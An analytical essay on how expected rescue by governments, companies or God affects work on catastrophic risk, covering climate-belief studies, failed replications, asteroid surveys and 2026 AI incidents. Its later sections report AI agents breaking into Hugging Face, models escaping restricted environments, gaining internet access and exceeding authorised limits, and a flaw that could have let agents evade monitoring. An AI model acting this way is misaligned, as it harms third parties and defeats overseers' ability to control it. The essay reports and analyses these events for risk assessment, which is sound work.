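This is a correlation, and politics makes it hard to interpret. *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action* (Dolan, 2013) reports that 76% of Republicans in the study's sample said they believed in the Second Coming. Republicans might oppose climate policy for reasons unrelated to religion, and statistical adjustments may not remove the whole difference. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* calls it absurd to conclude that believers probably don't care about environmental devastation.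 The result does not justify that conclusion, since a 12% difference in strong support still leaves many believers who want action.

The study also does not measure trust in rescue. Barker and Bearce argue that believers see less value in long-term policies because they expect society to have less time left. In the earlier models, this expectation lowers the value of the future and leaves s unchanged. Someone could believe that Christ will return soon and also that God will do nothing about the climate before then.

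Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, came closer to testing trust in protection. In one experiment, 61 people made sentences out of scrambled words, and half of them were given religious words such as "divine". They then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to take various risks. Those given the religious words averaged 2.61, compared with 2.32 for the rest. In another experiment, with 202 people, religious words raised participants' stated likelihood of taking a recreational risk they had already been considering, from 2.77 to 3.38 on a seven-point scale.

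The researchers thought that reminders of God made people feel protected. In another experiment, participants who had read about God rated activities such as motorcycling without a helmet as less dangerous. The effect did not extend to risks that people consider immoral. Mentioning God in an online advertisement increased clicks when the ad offered skydiving, but reduced them when it offered to teach people how to bribe. If reckless work on pathogens seems immoral, as Riedener argues it is, even the original results give little reason to expect believers to be careless about it.

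The main effect also failed to replicate. In *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, Gervais, McKee and Malik (2020) consulted the original researchers, preregistered their plans, and repeated the two scrambled-word experiments with 1,104 people. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Original effect | Replication effect | 95% confidence interval for the replication |
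|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take various risks | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| Likelihood of taking a recreational risk | 0.32 | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.06 |

Neither replication found a statistically significant effect, and the second's result was in the opposite direction. Believers did not respond differently from non-believers. Together, the two original experiments and the two replications favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of 11, although a very small effect remains possible. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication by Boyce and colleagues in 2023.

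These failures are better evidence about reminders of God than about belief in him. A Christian who already trusts God to protect her may behave no differently after unscrambling a sentence about him, even if her trust affects everything she does. But Kupor and colleagues also note that religious people generally take fewer risks than others. That gives us little reason to think faith makes people careless, though someone who avoids gambling and speeding could still rely on God to prevent extinction.

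### From floods to extinction

None of these studies covered human extinction, which people have different motives for preventing. Flood insurance protects the buyer's own home. The donor's $100,000 lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which is worth about $100 to her personally at $10 million per life. Expecting an even chance of rescue reduces that to $50. She had almost no selfish reason to give even before that reduction, so if she supports direct work, it is probably to help other people. Studies of how households protect themselves may not predict how she would react to the prospect of rescue.

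Expectations of rescue may be more relevant to companies that create risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses charity hazard in connection with advanced AI. If governments will pay for a disaster and do not charge companies for that protection, the companies have less reason to be careful. US government support for terrorism and nuclear insurance has this problem because it charges roughly flat rates instead of higher rates for greater risks, but it has arguably also encouraged companies to buy more private insurance. The effect of expected payouts on companies' care applies to disasters that leave someone to pay and someone to compensate. A company could not expect a bailout after human extinction, although it might still rely on a government to intervene in time.

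The harm from complacency depends on how effective the direct work was. As an illustration, suppose that expecting rescue cuts all direct work by 42%, the top of Landry and colleagues' range. Suppose also that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening without direct work or outside help, and that direct work reduces the risk in proportion to effort.

| | Full effort removes a tenth of the risk | Full effort removes nine tenths of the risk |
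|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no help | 9% | 1% |
| Full effort, help with s at 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Effort falls by 42%, help with s at 0.5 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Effort falls by 42%, no help | 9.4% | 4.8% |

Complacency matters little if direct work removes only a tenth of the risk, and people with a real safeguard are much safer even if they do less of that work. But when direct work removes nine tenths of the risk, doing less leaves people in more danger than if they had never had the safeguard, and the risk almost quintuples if the help does not come. Some of the money withdrawn from direct work may still do good if donors give it to malaria nets, but not if they keep it.

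## Whether governments and companies step in before a catastrophe

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how often governments and companies act in time to avert a catastrophe. They imagine people walking into a disaster without reacting, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution, and others predicted environmental disasters, resource shortages, or widespread computer failures at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most, and perhaps all, of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe without determined work to prevent it.

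He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters mix up warnings, which describe what will happen unless people act, with predictions, which describe what the forecaster would bet on. In the formula, a warning is an estimate of p and a prediction is an estimate of p(1 − s). If s is 0.5, a 20% warning and a 10% prediction describe the same danger, and someone who mistakes the warning for a prediction will think the remaining risk is twice as high as it is.

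The bias can also affect people who estimate the two separately. Suppose a forecaster puts p at 20% and expects governments to stop half of the catastrophes, so she predicts a 10% risk. If governments would stop three quarters, the remaining risk is 5% and direct work is worth half as much as she thinks.

Schubert treats this as one reason to worry somewhat less, though other considerations might outweigh it. He is unsure whether people who work on existential risk have the bias, since they have thought about these questions a lot and may have overcorrected. He also warns against using this argument to justify cutting direct work. An optimistic prediction can make itself false by reassuring people, just as a pessimistic one can by alarming them.

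One commenter compared Schubert's view to the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Schubert's claim is weaker, since he accepts that people sometimes do sleepwalk into disaster. Another commenter listed cases where they had: the diplomats of 1914 had more than a month to prevent a world war, and private traders before 2008 assumed that the authorities had solved recessions. Schubert replied that it was unclear whether these were errors of prediction. The outbreak of war in 1914 counts against his claim only if people had wrongly expected the diplomats to succeed.

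The commenter who wanted a representative sample of past warnings is harder to answer. People remember the disasters that somebody averted. Some of the other predicted disasters may never have been coming, and if so, their absence is no evidence about s. Luck accounts for some of the rest. Adams counted the avoidance of nuclear war as a success, but a commenter pointed out that the Cold War included several close calls and ended in a way that surprised everyone.

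Part of the record also comes from people who worked directly on a problem, such as the engineers who repaired software before 2000. An outsider could have treated their repairs as a safeguard, but the engineers could not have stopped work on the grounds that such problems usually get fixed.

### Dangers that leave no time

After reading the comments, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react, or be hard to observe beforehand. Voters may see it coming but care more about immediate problems. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, as with climate change, and the problem may be technically harder than people thought. He suspects that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that do not, so he recommends modelling the response to each risk separately.

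The speed of a catastrophe limits s, because governments need time to respond. Suppose a government stops every danger that gives at least six months' warning and no others. If 30% of catastrophes would give that much warning, s is 0.3, however competent the government is. If better monitoring raises that share to 60% and p is 10%, the remaining risk falls from 7% to 4%, even though the monitoring does nothing to the danger itself.

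### Asteroid detection

People have built this kind of monitoring for asteroids and measured its progress. A few survey programmes began in the early 1970s, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. In the early 1990s Congress asked NASA for a plan, and NASA proposed a survey with six large telescopes, but the survey did not go ahead in that form. In July 1994 a comet hit Jupiter, and some of its fragments left scars larger than the Earth in the planet's atmosphere (Astronomy, 2025). Landis and colleagues say the collision gave NASA's programme significant impetus. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. NASA reached the target at the end of 2010, using mostly older telescopes.

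Earlier direct work helped reveal this danger. Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker discovered the comet with David Levy, and Eugene Shoemaker had been surveying asteroids since the 1970s. The collision was also an unusually convenient warning, because it harmed no one while showing what an impact could do.

Astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids larger than a kilometre in 1998, roughly 20% of the total. The counts below come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025), and the shares are calculated from those counts.

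| Diameter | Found | Estimated number left to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 873 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 11,343 | 14,000 | 45% |

According to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, NASA also believes astronomers have found every near-Earth asteroid about 10 km across, the size of the one that may have wiped out the dinosaurs.

Detecting an asteroid helps only if people can then avert the damage. NASA changed the path of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that humanity has no deflection system ready to use. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, assumes at least a 1-in-20 chance that early detection would let people avert the damage, and calls this a placeholder. For a survey that finds 95% of large asteroids, s would be about 0.05 if the chance were 1 in 20 and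 about 0.47 if it were 1 in 2.

Most of the benefit so far has come from learning that the danger is smaller than it might have been. According to NASA, no known asteroid larger than 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years. Newberry puts the chance that an object 1 to 10 km across will cause a catastrophic impact in the next century at 1 in 5,000 before the surveys and 1 in 120,000 after them. For someone deciding whether to fund more searching, this 24-fold fall has the same effect as a safeguard of strength about 0.96.

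Further searching for large asteroids should therefore have a much lower priority than the original surveys had. Newberry's estimates understate the difference. He estimates that past work cost about $31,600 per life saved and that future work would cost about $75,000, but the second figure leaves out the 1-in-20 chance of averting the damage. Including that chance raises the cost of future work to about $1.5 million per life saved, 48 times that of past work.

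His figures for extinction even suggest that searching has become cheaper, at under $1,800 per life compared with $18,000 for past work. Here the lower figure omits both the 1-in-20 chance and his assumption that an impact by an object over 10 km has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Including them raises the cost to $3.6 million. (Newberry describes the paper as a working draft that probably contains errors.)

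The forum post *How much funding would it take to fully fund all extinction risk* uses a figure that includes both adjustments. By that figure, spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids over 10 km would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in 300 billion. The post compares this with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that spending $250 billion on strengthening healthcare systems would lower it by about one in 2.2 million. The healthcare spending would remove about 650 times as much risk per dollar.

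NASA has been slower to find smaller asteroids, which could devastate a region. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, and it has found less than half. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* describes a shortage of staff. In 2014 the programme had one full-time employee overseeing it. An inspector general's report that year gave officials the justification they needed to set up a planetary defence office, which opened in January 2016. The office is now back to one full-time federal employee, helped by fewer than ten people who work on it part-time. NASA also expects its planetary defence funding to drop significantly after fiscal year 2027. A space telescope due for launch in 2028 would need 10 to 12 years to complete the survey, so NASA would meet the target about two decades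 late.

A slow response was good enough for this danger. NASA took 16 years after the collision with Jupiter to reach the first target, but the chance of a catastrophic impact in that time was only about 1 in 31,000, based on a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies have had to respond much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, so the danger was hard to observe, in Schubert's sense, even for the company running the agents.

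The table lists the main voluntary responses that followed.

| Response | Trigger | Timing | Binding? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | An unreleased model escaped its restricted environment | Announced 29 days after OpenAI identified its agents | No | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A research model gained limited internet access | Began on the day of the incident | No | 11 days |
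| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Before the planned October release | No | No end date when the news broke |
| White House accord | Rising concern about AI safety | 11 weeks after the intrusion | No | Still active in December, before most of its deadlines |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety in August. But the next incident came on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. OpenAI contained it and paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and barred internet access. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI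 Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Training resumed on 1 October. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

OpenAI's two training pauses followed escapes, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, without an accident outside the company prompting the decision. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

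### The accord and the laws

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Robles' *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

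Most of the accord's controls were not yet in place when officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have hired the auditors more than five months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

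Some of the government's action on AI began before the intrusion. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thinks the order was a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. Baker Botts links increased pressure from federal agencies, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies, to the summer's breaches. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. The breaches may still have intensified the investigation.

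The laws with more force have taken longer. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the enforcement date was fixed in 2024, so the timing was not a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Illinois also has a binding audit law, but the audits do not start until 2028, at least 17 months after the intrusion.

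Voluntary commitments are quicker to make but easier to withdraw. Anthropic, another AI company, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026, about two and a half years after first publishing the policy that contained it. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company could still choose to pause, but people can no longer count on the pledge when pausing would set the company back most.

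OpenAI lost 11 days of training to its pauses, which is little compared with what a more serious danger might require. A company that accepts that delay may not stop for two years while its rivals continue.

### Whether the help depends on direct work

Some of the help in 2026 came from people who were already doing direct work. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August, about six weeks after it ended. They could hardly have published so soon if they had first needed to find funding and train staff.

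In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If the repairs work, this is fairly good evidence that evaluators caused a safety improvement. The inspector general's role in creating NASA's planetary defence office is similar evidence from the asteroid case.

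The campaigners' effect is much less clear. Crowell & Moring describe "mounting calls to regulate" before the accord, but say the White House apparently went the other way by endorsing self-policing. The calls may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive to companies that feared a law, or they may have made no difference. The accord's plan for outside auditors resembles work that safety researchers were already doing, but that does not show that the researchers caused it.

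Some of s would remain even if nobody were doing direct work, because Hugging Face itself disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI has commercial and legal reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other organisations.

The part of this response that would disappear without the work being funded can make a large difference to a donor. Suppose the risk before any response is 10%, and that governments and companies would avert 30% of catastrophes with the help of independent evaluators but only 20% without it. The remaining risk is 7% with the evaluators and 8% without them, so their work removes one percentage point of risk, entirely by raising s, the share of catastrophes averted. A donor who treats the 30% as fixed would conclude that the evaluators remove no risk, and would be discounting their work because of a response that it helps produce.

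She should use the 20% when she asks what would happen without the evaluators. But someone deciding whether to fund unrelated pandemic work can use the 30%, if that figure also applies to pandemics, because that funding decision will not affect the evaluators.

### From small incidents to a larger danger

The responses in 2026 give Schubert some support. OpenAI paused training after serious incidents although no law required it to, and it acted faster in September than in the summer. A forecast that companies would carry on as usual would have been wrong.

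But a pause after an incident helps only if people survive the incident. Governments and companies can avert a much larger catastrophe this way only if a smaller incident warns them first, they act on the warning in time, and their action works. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 50%, 80% and 40%. Then s is their product, 0.16. If the record of 2026 persuaded us that governments and companies would certainly act in time, s would rise only to 0.2, and direct work would keep 80% of its value instead of 84%.

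The record provides little evidence about the other two figures. Nobody knows how often a smaller accident would precede a catastrophe. The September incident shows that the August measures did not stop every escape, though OpenAI contained that one. Failures may also be correlated, because the AI systems most able to cause a catastrophe may also be the best at avoiding the monitoring that would prompt a response.

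The absence of an AI catastrophe so far in 2026 is also only weak evidence about s. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1% without any outside help, the probability of a safe year would be 99% with s at 0 and 99.9% with s at 0.9. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should now put the probability that s is 0.9 at about 50.2%.
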